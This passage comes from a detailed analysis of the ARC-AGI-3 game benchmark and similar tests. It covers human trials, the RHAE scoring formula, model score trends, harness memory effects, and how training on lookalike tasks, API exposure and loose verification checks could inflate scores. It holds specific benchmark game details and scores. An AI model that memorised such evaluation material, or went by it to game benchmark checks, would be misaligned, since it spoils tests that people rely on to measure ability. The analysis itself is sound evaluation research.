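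The evidence that gg-bench's games are new is weaker. Verma and colleagues compared the games' code using plagiarism-detection software, which scores similarity from 0 to 1. The median game scored 0.41 against its closest match, compared with 0.72 for known examples of plagiarism, and part of that 0.41 came from standard code that every game needs. But the test compared the games only with one another, and games with different code can still use old ideas. In one game, for example, players cast spells that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors.

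The filtering also raised the share of number games from 20.3% to 36.7% and cut the share of combat games from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because combat games were harder for o1 to program correctly. Players read the rules before they start, so gg-bench measures how well they can use new rules, not whether they can discover them.

AutumnBench is closer to ARC-AGI-3, with coloured grids, arrow keys and clicks. A player first explores a world without any goal or reward, restarting it as often as necessary. In one world, for example, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. When the player chooses to move on, one of three tests begins:

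- In the prediction test, the player sees a sequence of frames with parts covered up and chooses the correct final picture from six options.
- In the change test, one of the rules changes partway through, and the player has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit, and an answer given before the change earns nothing.
- In the planning test, the player has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

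AutumnBench's tests can show separately what a player has learned. In ARC-AGI-3, a low score could mean that a player misunderstood the rules, guessed the wrong goal or planned badly, whereas AutumnBench can identify a player who predicts well but cannot plan. However, its score does not penalize exploration, so a player who learns a world in 5,000 moves can get the same mark as one who learns it in 50. Warrier and colleagues state that their worlds meet the three requirements for novel games, although the collection includes Atari-like games and the old strategy game Nim. In such cases, the particular rules may be newer to the player than the type of game.

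AI GameStore gets its variety from games that people have already made. The team collected thousands of games, mostly from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, and kept those with good ratings and many reviews that a player could learn in a few minutes. A language model rewrote each game in a standard format, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This took about 30 minutes per game. Each player has two minutes of game time to score points, and the software pauses the game every second so that a slow model has time to choose its moves.

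The score sets the median person's result at 100 in each game and takes the geometric mean over all the games, so a very low score on one game reduces the overall score more than it would in an ordinary average. A model that scores 100 on one game and 1 on another gets 10 instead of about 50. The lowest possible score for a game is 1, because a single zero would make the overall score zero.

AI GameStore's games are representative of what people play, but they are not especially new. The team checked that its versions stayed close to the originals, and people rated the mechanics 85.6 for similarity to the source game, against 16.8 for unrelated games. These ratings are good evidence that the copies are faithful, but they also give reason to suspect that models already know how many of the games work. Ying and colleagues had warned in 2025 that guides to popular games would let a model avoid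 learning for itself. AI GameStore has a stronger claim to novelty in its variants, for which people propose new mechanics, and in its ability to keep adding games as developers release them.

### Closed rules and fixed goals

Despite their different sources, all four benchmarks are closed worlds. A program determines everything that can happen, and players can act only through the controls it provides. They cannot bring in a new tool, ask someone who knows the game or decide to work on a different problem. These limits make the games easy to repeat and score, and make some of them small enough to map completely.

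Most of the games are also predictable. Rudakov and colleagues report that in the released preview games, the same action in the same state always had the same result. ARC Prize's replay check suggests that the hidden games are at least reproducible. A player can therefore often learn what a key does in a given situation by pressing it once. Some other benchmarks involve more chance. In AutumnBench, 17 of the 43 worlds have random events, and 11.7% of the games in gg-bench are games of chance. If a key worked only seven times in ten, one press would show very little, and the player would have to judge how many trials were worth making.

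In every case, the goal is fixed before the player starts. gg-bench states it in the rules, AI GameStore expresses it as points, and AutumnBench reveals it after the exploration. ARC-AGI-3 leaves players to find it, but the function that checks for a win already defines it.

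## Human trials and the efficiency score

ARC Prize tested each game on members of the public before it could enter the benchmark. To score models, ARC Prize compares their action counts with the counts recorded in those tests.

### How ARC Prize tested people

The sessions ran three days a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games and played for about 428 hours in all. They came from a range of professions, and ARC Prize did not select them for any special skill. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the participant finished. ARC Prize prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on one game and stopped them after 30. Players could restart the current level but had only one attempt at each game.

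The one-attempt rule prevents memory of an earlier game from affecting the results. ARC Prize had action counts from people who played its preview games online in 2025, but it decided not to use them for scoring because some of those people might have played anonymously before logging in.

ARC Prize also tried to give people and models the same information. According to its separate report on the trials, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants read the same short prompt as the models and knew which actions each game offered. Nobody told them that the games came from ARC Prize or had anything to do with AI.

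This report gives the number of participants as 458, 28 fewer than in the paper. Excluded sessions may account for the difference. ARC Prize removed a small number of people who rushed through the games and often abandoned the hard ones to try more of the easy ones. It also did not count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. Both rules remove people who gave up early, which raises the share of recorded attempts that succeeded.

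### What "humans can solve 100%" means

A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people, playing independently, finished every level. Games that failed this test went back to their developers for changes or were removed. The selection rule therefore guarantees that "humans can solve 100%" in the sense that at least two people fully solved each game, not that any one person solved them all. Nobody had the chance to do that, since participants got through about nine games per session and the benchmark has 135.

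A game can satisfy this rule and still be hard for most people. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it.

ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. The paper says that exactly ten people tried each game, but ARC Prize's table shows 10 to 15 plays for most games and 54 for one, lp85. Players completed every level in 145 of the 342 plays (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. Many of those who didn't finish came close. In bp35, for example, at least eight of these 12 players completed six or more of the nine levels.

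The human score for ARC-AGI-2 was also hard to interpret. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the score of 100% meant that at least two people had solved at least part of each task, and no known person has scored 100% on the hidden tasks used to test models.

OpenAI used ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that an average tester would score 48% on the public games under the same rules as a model. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, because it published the estimate while arguing that the test conditions underrated its own model. But the figure falls within an independent estimate that put the human average between 40% and 80%. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 made that estimate by reading approximate values from ARC Prize's charts, with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

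The 48% average probably understates what people could do if they kept trying. Many seem to have given up early, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20-minute prompt. Each finished game paid $5, so it made sense to move on to an easier one.

The figure may not hold for the hidden games either. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as harder than the public games, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize says the semi-private set is easier than the public one and expects higher scores on it.

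### How the score is calculated

RHAE starts with a human baseline for each level. ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished the level from fewest actions to most and uses the middle person's action count. With an even number of finishers, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline comes from the third person whether four or five people finished.

Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the model took. The score for the level is

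$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model also takes 10, the level scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores 1%. A level the model does not finish scores zero.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because a simple ratio would give half credit for using twice as many actions as people, which it considered too generous. The limit of 1.15 prevents a shortcut on one level from dominating the score for the whole game. If a model used two actions to complete a level that takes people 20, its uncapped score for that level would be 100 times the normal maximum.

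The level scores then go into a weighted average. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the easy early levels count least. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction caps the score for the whole game, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The final RHAE is the unweighted average of the scores for all games.

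ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths vary. In the public game vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50. If the score used the total for the game, wasting five actions on level 6 would matter as much as using twice as many actions as needed on level 1.

ARC Prize's publications are inconsistent about how the limit of 1.15 applies. The formula above follows its current documentation, which caps a level's score at 1.15, or 115%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), a paper about an agent built for the benchmark, gives the same formula. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* also gives 115% as the maximum, but its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level to score 132%.

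The difference between the documentation's rule and the paper's equation affects how much a model can make up for a weak level. Suppose a model reaches the maximum score on each of the first four levels of a five-level game. Under the documentation's rule, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's equation, it can use about 68% more. Either way, ARC Prize was wrong to say in its report on the human trials that a score of 100% means a model matched or beat the baseline on every level.

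### A five-level example

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. The table shows how different performances would score.

| Levels finished | Actions compared with the baseline | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Equal | 100% |
| First four | Equal | 66.7% |
| All five | 1.5 times as many | 44.4% |
| First three | Equal | 40% |
| All five | Twice as many | 25% |

A model that finishes the game with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. A model that completes the first three levels at human efficiency but never solves the two hardest levels scores 40%. The first model would also score 40% if it used only about 58% more actions than the baseline.

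ARC Prize says that the scoring always rewards finishing more levels, and within a single run each extra level does raise the score. But one model can outscore another without finishing more levels, because the score also depends on how many actions each model takes. Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness, for example, would fit a model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or one that played at human efficiency but missed more than a third of the levels by weight. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a model can solve unfamiliar games should therefore also look at how many levels it finished.

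momom2 objects that the square punishes below-human play for no good reason, while the caps leave little room to show better-than-human play, so that RHAE is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches people. This is overstated for models near the human level, because 1.2 and 1.5 times the baseline give clearly different scores, 69% and 44%. It is a fair description of the lower end. A model that finishes every level with four times the baseline scores about 6%, and a reader could easily take that for near-total failure.

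The game cap also helps check OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Five of the public games (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33) had exactly ten plays, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each player finished. If everyone had been perfectly efficient on the levels they completed, the average over these games would have been about 67%. The real average must be lower because some players needed more actions than the baseline, so an average of 48% over all 25 games is quite plausible.

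### Changes to the human baseline

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that a level could score no more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the current baseline, the median player, and raised the limit to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games that day, so public scores from before and after the change are based on different rules and different versions of most of the games.

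ARC Prize gave two reasons for the new rules. In at least one level, an early choice that players could not evaluate in advance could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a standard that others could not match. Also, because the score for each level was capped at 100%, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100% overall, even after beating it comfortably on every other level.

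The change of baseline can greatly raise the score of a model that can finish levels. If the second-best person took 20 actions and the median person took 30, a model that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Few models could finish many levels in April, so the immediate effect was small. ARC Prize estimated a rise of half a percentage point for both people and models, which looks too high for most of the models tested at launch. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* published six days later lists scores of 0.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

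The median is less sensitive to one exceptional player, but it can still depend on very few people. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, and only two finished the last level of sp80, which accounts for 29% of that game's score. In both cases the baseline is the slower of the two. If that person wandered around for a while before solving the level, it would be much easier for every model to score well on it.

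### Stopping a model at five times the baseline

Running a large model through hundreds of moves is expensive, so ARC Prize ends an attempt when the model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because of the squared penalty. A level finished at five times the baseline gets only 4% of its possible score, so the cutoff can't remove more than that on that level.

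But levels come in a fixed order, so a model that has to stop on level 2 never reaches levels 3, 4 and 5, which carry 12 of the 15 points in a five-level game. A model that finishes level 1 at the baseline, needs six times the baseline on level 2 while it works out a rule, and could then play the rest at human efficiency would score 87% without the limit but only 6.7% with it.

ARC Prize's claim holds for a model that is slow throughout. A model that needs six times the baseline on every level would score 2.8% without the limit and zero with it. But the claim depends on models being about equally slow on all levels, and there is some evidence against this. In the public game cd82, two of 11 people never got past level 2, but most of the other nine finished the game. ARC Prize also observed that frontier models (the most capable ones available) tend to play at roughly human efficiency once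 they understand how a game works. Such a model could take a long time on one level and very little on the next.

The action limit is tightest on the short early levels, where a player knows least. On the first level of vc33, a model gets fewer than 25 actions to find out what the game is about. People had time limits but no limit on actions. Only a rerun without the action limit would show how many points a particular model loses because of it.

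### Astra's action counts and the human baseline

RHAE cannot show how far ahead of people a model is, because the score for a level stops rising once the model uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize therefore compared Astra's action counts with the baseline directly. With the Provider Adapter harness and "max" reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity on its measure of action efficiency. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the games might need much more exploration than a person.

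ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once, so chance could have affected the exact percentages. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, because Astra scored high under this harness at every effort level.

In one way, the published figures understate Astra's lead over a typical tester, if testers who got stuck are counted. ARC Prize's summary refers to "the median tested human", but the baseline for each level includes only people who finished it. On the last level of sp80, this excludes ten of the 12 players.

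But the median is also far from the best human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two stricter reference points. One is the fewest actions that any first-time player needed on each level, and the other is an estimate of the fewest that someone who already understood the game would need. ARC Prize's parity claim is based on neither, so it does not show that Astra learns faster than the quickest people.

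The human players also had little reason to save actions. They earned money for finishing games within a 90-minute session, and pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than thinking it through. A few restarted levels to find a more efficient solution, although this usually took them longer. According to OpenAI, models are not told how ARC Prize will score them either, but only the humans could lose a chance to earn $5 by thinking longer before each move. A trial that paid people for using fewer actions would give a much better estimate of Astra's lead.

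People also see each frame as a picture, while models receive text. Banwait, an independent researcher, tested how much this matters by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The human baseline was about 10 actions.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
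| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

Banwait ran this test only once, on one easy level, and was developing an agent based on the idea that perception is the main difficulty, but the difference in results between numbers and a picture is too large to ignore. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format doesn't limit models, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game when it had software with a suitable strategy. That shows a model can overcome the format with help, but the format could still make the game harder.

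If text is a handicap, Astra beat the baseline despite it. Text may also have advantages. It gives the exact position of every cell, whereas a person has to judge distances by eye, and a model that can look back at earlier text does not need to remember what a button did. ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad, while the Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's reasoning from one move to the next.

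The action count also leaves out how much people and models think. People had to do their thinking within the session, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Astra's run at "max" effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. These amounts are not directly comparable, since most of a tester's fee pays for their time and willingness to take part, while a model's price is whatever its provider charges. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a tester's brain uses in a whole session would cost 0.6 cents at household electricity prices.

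## Model scores under the standard harness, and the question of preparation

The longest series of model scores on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that ARC Prize has used in some version to test models since March 2026. On the semi-private games, the best model at launch scored 0.50%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

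### A rise from 0.5% to 62.7%

These percentages are hard to picture, so the table also converts each score into levels. The public games have about seven levels each. The last column shows how many levels of a seven-level game a model would have to finish, at human efficiency, to get the same score. (Actual runs are a mixture of finished games, slow wins and early failures.)

| Model | Score | Equivalent levels out of seven |
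|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 5.4 |

By this conversion, Opus 5 is roughly two levels ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra is roughly two levels ahead of Opus 5. The launch models made little progress. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human baseline, so any level a model finishes earns at least 4% of that level's possible score. A model that scored 0.5% can therefore have finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

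Progress was uneven at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both lower than the older Opus 4.6's score. The improvement was much clearer in July, when Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Several later models have scored higher than Astra's 62.7%, but not necessarily under the same conditions. ARC Prize's *Results* list, which runs to 20 November 2026, includes GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. ARC Prize does not name the harness in this list, and the 99.95% it gives for GPT-6 is the Provider Adapter score. The other scores near 100% may also be Provider Adapter scores, so they cannot be added to the series of Standard scores. Claude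 Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score in the list.

The rise is also far from universal. In the list, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 11%. In October and November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%.

### Changes to the test during the series

The test changed between March and September, which makes the early scores especially hard to compare. In April, ARC Prize made the scoring rules more lenient. Before that, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. Afterwards Opus 4.6 led. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which more lenient rules cannot explain, so something else must have changed too. These differences are too small to be a good basis for ranking the models.

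The instructions also changed. The launch prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not suggest using the reply for notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (SOTA means "state of the art") links to a new default prompt that invites the model to write down what it wants to keep. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models with it, so some of the increase from Opus 4.7's 0.18% to Opus 4.8's 1.5% may be due to the new wording.

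Spending also differed between runs. Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run, and ARC Prize announced a fixed maximum per game for future tests. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still sets a $10,000 limit for any semi-private run, but Astra's 62.7% run, with reasoning effort at "max", cost $26,098. That is about $475 per game, while a $10,000 budget would allow about $182. An earlier model that had to stop when it reached the limit would look worse by comparison. Astra's run with reasoning effort at "none" cost even more, $49,791, probably because a model that plays badly needs more turns.

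A common interface can also put some providers at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize connected to GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in July came from the connection. Reasoning effort also complicates the comparison between Opus 5 and Astra. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at "high", where Astra scored 54.8%. When both models run at "high", Astra's lead is 25 points instead of 33, although each provider decides what "high" means.

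Comparing OpenAI's two models avoids the differences between providers. The score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. A larger budget may have helped Astra, but the other known changes to the test came too early to explain that rise.

### Learning, note-taking and practice

A model's score can rise because the model has become better at working out unfamiliar games, because it makes better use of the interface, or because it has practised on similar games. All three reduce wasted actions, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

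Under the Standard harness, using the interface well mostly means taking good notes. A model that understands a rule on one turn may have to rediscover it later if it did not write the rule down. This could explain why Astra scored higher with reasoning effort at "none" than at "low". With no private reasoning, the model has to do any reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At "low", some of that reasoning may become private, and the harness discards it. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but more reasoning would otherwise be expected to help.

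It is debatable whether better note-taking should count as better learning. A student who writes down the right things learns more from a lecture, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. But a person playing the same game rarely has to write everything down to remember it, so a model that gets better at taking notes may mostly have adapted to an artificial handicap.

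The scoring can also make a modest improvement in learning look large. A model that gets stuck on level 2 loses nearly the whole score for the game, while a slightly better model that finds the one idea the first model missed might finish it. The jump from 30% to 63% therefore does not mean that Astra learns twice as well as Opus 5.

### Training on lookalike tasks

Preparation does not require leaked answers, or even a look at the hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop that would have worked for the earlier, static versions of the benchmark:

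1. A model generates new tasks in the style of the benchmark, such as pairs of grids with a hidden rule.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the verified solutions, then starts again with the improved model.

The loop can produce millions of tasks. If they cover the possible rules densely enough, nearly every hidden task will resemble one the model has already solved. The model then needs to learn much less during the test, and perhaps nothing. Step 3 is essential because without a reliable check the model would also train on its own mistakes. ARC tasks suit the method because a program can compare an answer grid with the correct one, cell by cell.

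The 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition showed that targeted engineering can help a small model outscore much larger ones. The winning team, NVARC from Nvidia, scored 24% with a model of 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Earlier in the competition period, much larger general-purpose models had scored about 3%. NVARC trained its model on artificial tasks but also continued training it during the test, so the 24% does not show how much practice on the artificial tasks helped by itself.

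Interactive games make some parts of the loop easier and others harder. The game detects a win, and counting actions shows which winning runs are the most efficient, so a developer could train on those. But a game can last hundreds of moves, so each attempt takes a lot of compute. The games also have to be playable, and most of the games o1 wrote for Verma and colleagues failed their checks.

A developer preparing a model for ARC-AGI-3 would already have some material to work with. In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize counted more than a million games played on the benchmark, and it had records of the two models' moves and reasoning from every public game they had played. Such records can enter a model's training data even if the developer doesn't plan to prepare for the test.

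Besides a routine for the opening moves, practice on similar games would probably teach a model to read large grids of numbers and to judge which facts are worth noting. It would not teach the rules of a hidden game unless the practice games happened to include the same rules. If the hidden games are as new as ARC Prize intends, even a well-prepared model has something to learn in each one.

One could object that such practice is not overfitting, since people also get better at picking up new games by playing many of them, and we don't consider that a flaw. If practice on invented grid games also helped a model learn an unfamiliar programming language faster, it would have made the model a more general learner. But if it helped only with grid games, the higher score would be accurate for the benchmark but misleading about the model's ability to learn nearly anything else.

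### Exposure in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Developers sometimes disclose that they prepared a model for a benchmark. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The system scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. OpenAI broke no rule, because the public tasks exist for training, but o3 had practised on a format that was new to most human test-takers. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so results for the released version cannot show how much the practice helped.

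Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose almost as fast. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. By December, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% and a system from Poetiq had reached 54%, according to ARC Prize (2025). GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and several models have since passed 94%. ARC Prize believes that training on similar tasks, intentional or not, affected results on both static benchmarks (*ARC-AGI-3*).

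Training on lookalike tasks would produce such a rise, but so would better reasoning or more computation per task. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that base models, which have not been trained to reason at length before answering, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that models can solve ARC tasks just because their training data from the web includes them. It does not rule out the loop described above, which trains a model on reasoning as well as on tasks and answers.

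In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55% and 72.44%). A high score on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles evidently does little to predict how a model will do in ARC-AGI-3's games. Preparation for the static format could explain the difference in ARC-AGI-3 scores, but the games also require exploration and memory, and ARC Prize may have used different harnesses for the two models.

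The most specific evidence about preparation is still Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code, which its prompt did not mention. The model had almost certainly seen some ARC material, but knowing the code does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle. It could have learned the code from a few web pages or from a million practice tasks, and its use of the code does not show which.

One way to test for an effect would be to shuffle the numbers that represent colours, so that 3 no longer stood for green. This would leave the logic of most puzzles unchanged, so a drop in the score would suggest that the model relied on the familiar format. An unchanged score would prove little, because a developer could have shuffled the colours in the practice tasks too. The best experiment would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one received ARC-like tasks, and then test both.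 In practice only the developers can do that, and their commercial interest in a high score makes them poorly suited to judge the result.

### Safeguards and leakage through the API

ARC Prize's rules are good at preventing the crudest forms of preparation. A program that memorises the public games gains nothing on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize does not report scores on those games there. Companies can still publish those scores themselves, as OpenAI did in July.

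ARC Prize also restricts whose models it tests. Its policy requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has to make its models generally useful. This probably discourages developers from building a model that can only solve ARC puzzles, but it doesn't discourage them from adding a large set of practice games to the training of an otherwise useful model. Doing so would make the model no worse for customers and might bring good publicity.

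ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to detect overfitting. A narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private games are no longer hidden. This check requires knowing how large the gap would be without overfitting, but ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, compared with 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The semi-private games may be harder, or the model may have been more familiar with the public games.

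ARC Prize also allows a wide tolerance when it verifies outside submissions. It treats ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public and hidden games as in good agreement if they differ by no more than 15 percentage points, so a system with 13% on the public games and zero on the hidden ones would pass. The comparison cannot show whether a model had seen the games if it scores nearly 100% on both sets, because the gap would be small either way.

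Testing through an API creates a separate risk, because the provider, or another company that hosts the model, receives every frame of a semi-private game. Astra's published results cover six effort levels under two harnesses, or 660 plays of the 55 games. A record of one successful play shows a route to the win and contains enough information to reconstruct much of the game's rules.

ARC Prize forbids providers to retain the data, but it cannot inspect their computers, so the ban depends on contracts and trust. It also disables web search, because a search could leak parts of a task to the internet. ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year, which would limit how long any leaked game stays useful.

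A leak could explain Astra's score only if OpenAI had saved hidden games from an earlier test, in breach of its agreement, and used them in training. Practice on similar games is a much more plausible concern because it would require neither a breach nor access to the hidden set, and ARC Prize's secrecy rules do little to prevent it.

### The Kaggle competition

ARC Prize keeps another 55 games for a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. These games never go to an outside model provider, so they avoid the leakage risk. But ARC Prize cannot use them to check Astra's score without sending them to OpenAI, which would make them no more private than the semi-private set.

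The competitors therefore use much smaller models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions strict computing limits but gives no amount. An earlier version of the page, titled *Leaderboard*, gives a budget of $50 for 120 tasks (about 42 cents each), which fits the static ARC-AGI-2 contest. Astra's best Standard run cost roughly a thousand times as much per game as that budget allows per task.

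The 2026 competition awarded its first milestone prizes for entries submitted by 30 June. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three winners but does not list their scores, so it is more useful for what the teams learned than for comparison with Astra. Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, which uses the 27-billion-parameter open model Qwen 3.6 and lets it write short programs as it plays. Reki and forge, which came second and third, both show pictures of the game to Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model, and ask it for the next action or actions.

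These entries also involve preparation, since their developers built them for this benchmark. Reki, for example, includes a rule that favours clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours when the program needs a fallback or is exploring. This rule came from a person rather than the model. Competitors must publish their code to receive a prize, so anyone can see such rules. But the code doesn't reveal the training data behind Qwen and Gemma, and either model might have been trained on similar games.

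Hand-built additions did not always help. Tufa Labs found that custom tools made its model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. The best run of forge used none of the extra machinery its developer had built. This is some evidence that progress on the private games depends more on the underlying model than on tricks for the format, although it comes from the teams' own accounts of a few systems. The developer of forge also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict a system's place on the leaderboard, as expected if the private games really are different.

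## Tests that change only what the model remembers

The Kaggle teams changed the model, the pictures and the tools together, so their results can't show how much any one change mattered. OpenAI and ARC Prize have each run a narrower comparison, in which one model plays the same games under two conditions that differ mainly in what it can remember. The better memory raised the score by 25 points in OpenAI's experiment and by 36 points or more in ARC Prize's.

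### What the model receives on each turn

Under the Standard harness, a turn has four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the instructions, as much of the history as fits, and the newest frame.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness finds the action in the reply and passes it to the game.
4. The harness adds the visible reply and the next frame to the history and discards the private reasoning. If the history is now too long, it drops the oldest messages.

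ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains that in the third step, the harness prompts the model again if its structured command is invalid, so a formatting error does not use up a move.

The Provider Adapter harness differs in the first and last steps. OpenAI explained how the same two features work in its own harness. Each request includes the identifier of the model's previous response, which OpenAI's service uses to restore the earlier conversation, including the model's private reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, the service summarises it and the model continues from the summary. ARC Prize calls the retained reasoning "opaque" because its staff can't read it.

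Suppose a model pushes a grey block on its fifth move and a gap opens in the far wall. In its private reasoning, it considers three explanations: the push opened the gap, the gap opens every five moves, or the gap opens whenever the player stands in a certain row. It rules out the last two by checking earlier frames, then writes the note "grey block opens gap". Three moves later, the gap closes. Under the Standard harness, the model has its note but not the reasoning behind it, so it may have to reconsider the explanations it rejected. If its reasoning is retained, it can start from what it already ruled out.

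OpenAI saw this kind of waste when it examined the games its model GPT-5.6 Sol had played under ARC Prize's harness. The model spent a long time on every action because it had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

The length limit causes a separate loss. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold 42 full-size frames without separators or notes, and adding a space after every cell would reduce that to 21. Moves that set off an animation fill the limit faster, since each can return several frames. On a level that takes people 50 actions, a model may take up to 250 before ARC Prize stops it, and the frames from those actions would fill the limit about six times.

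Under rolling truncation, the model therefore can no longer see the beginning of a long level while it is still playing it. Any notes in the dropped messages are presumably lost too, unless the model has copied them into a later reply. OpenAI adds that the context window is nearly full for much of a long game, which can make the model perform slightly worse.

Compaction loses information too, because a summary can leave out a detail that becomes important later. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this problem in long programming sessions, where a summary may omit why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI is introducing an alternative in Codex, its programming tool, in which Astra keeps notes and can also search its earlier context windows. Notes are therefore not necessarily a poor form of memory, but the Standard harness is severe because the model can't look up anything it didn't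 write down once the old messages are gone.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, first with ARC Prize's harness and then with a version that retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). GPT-5.6 Sol with the new harness solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

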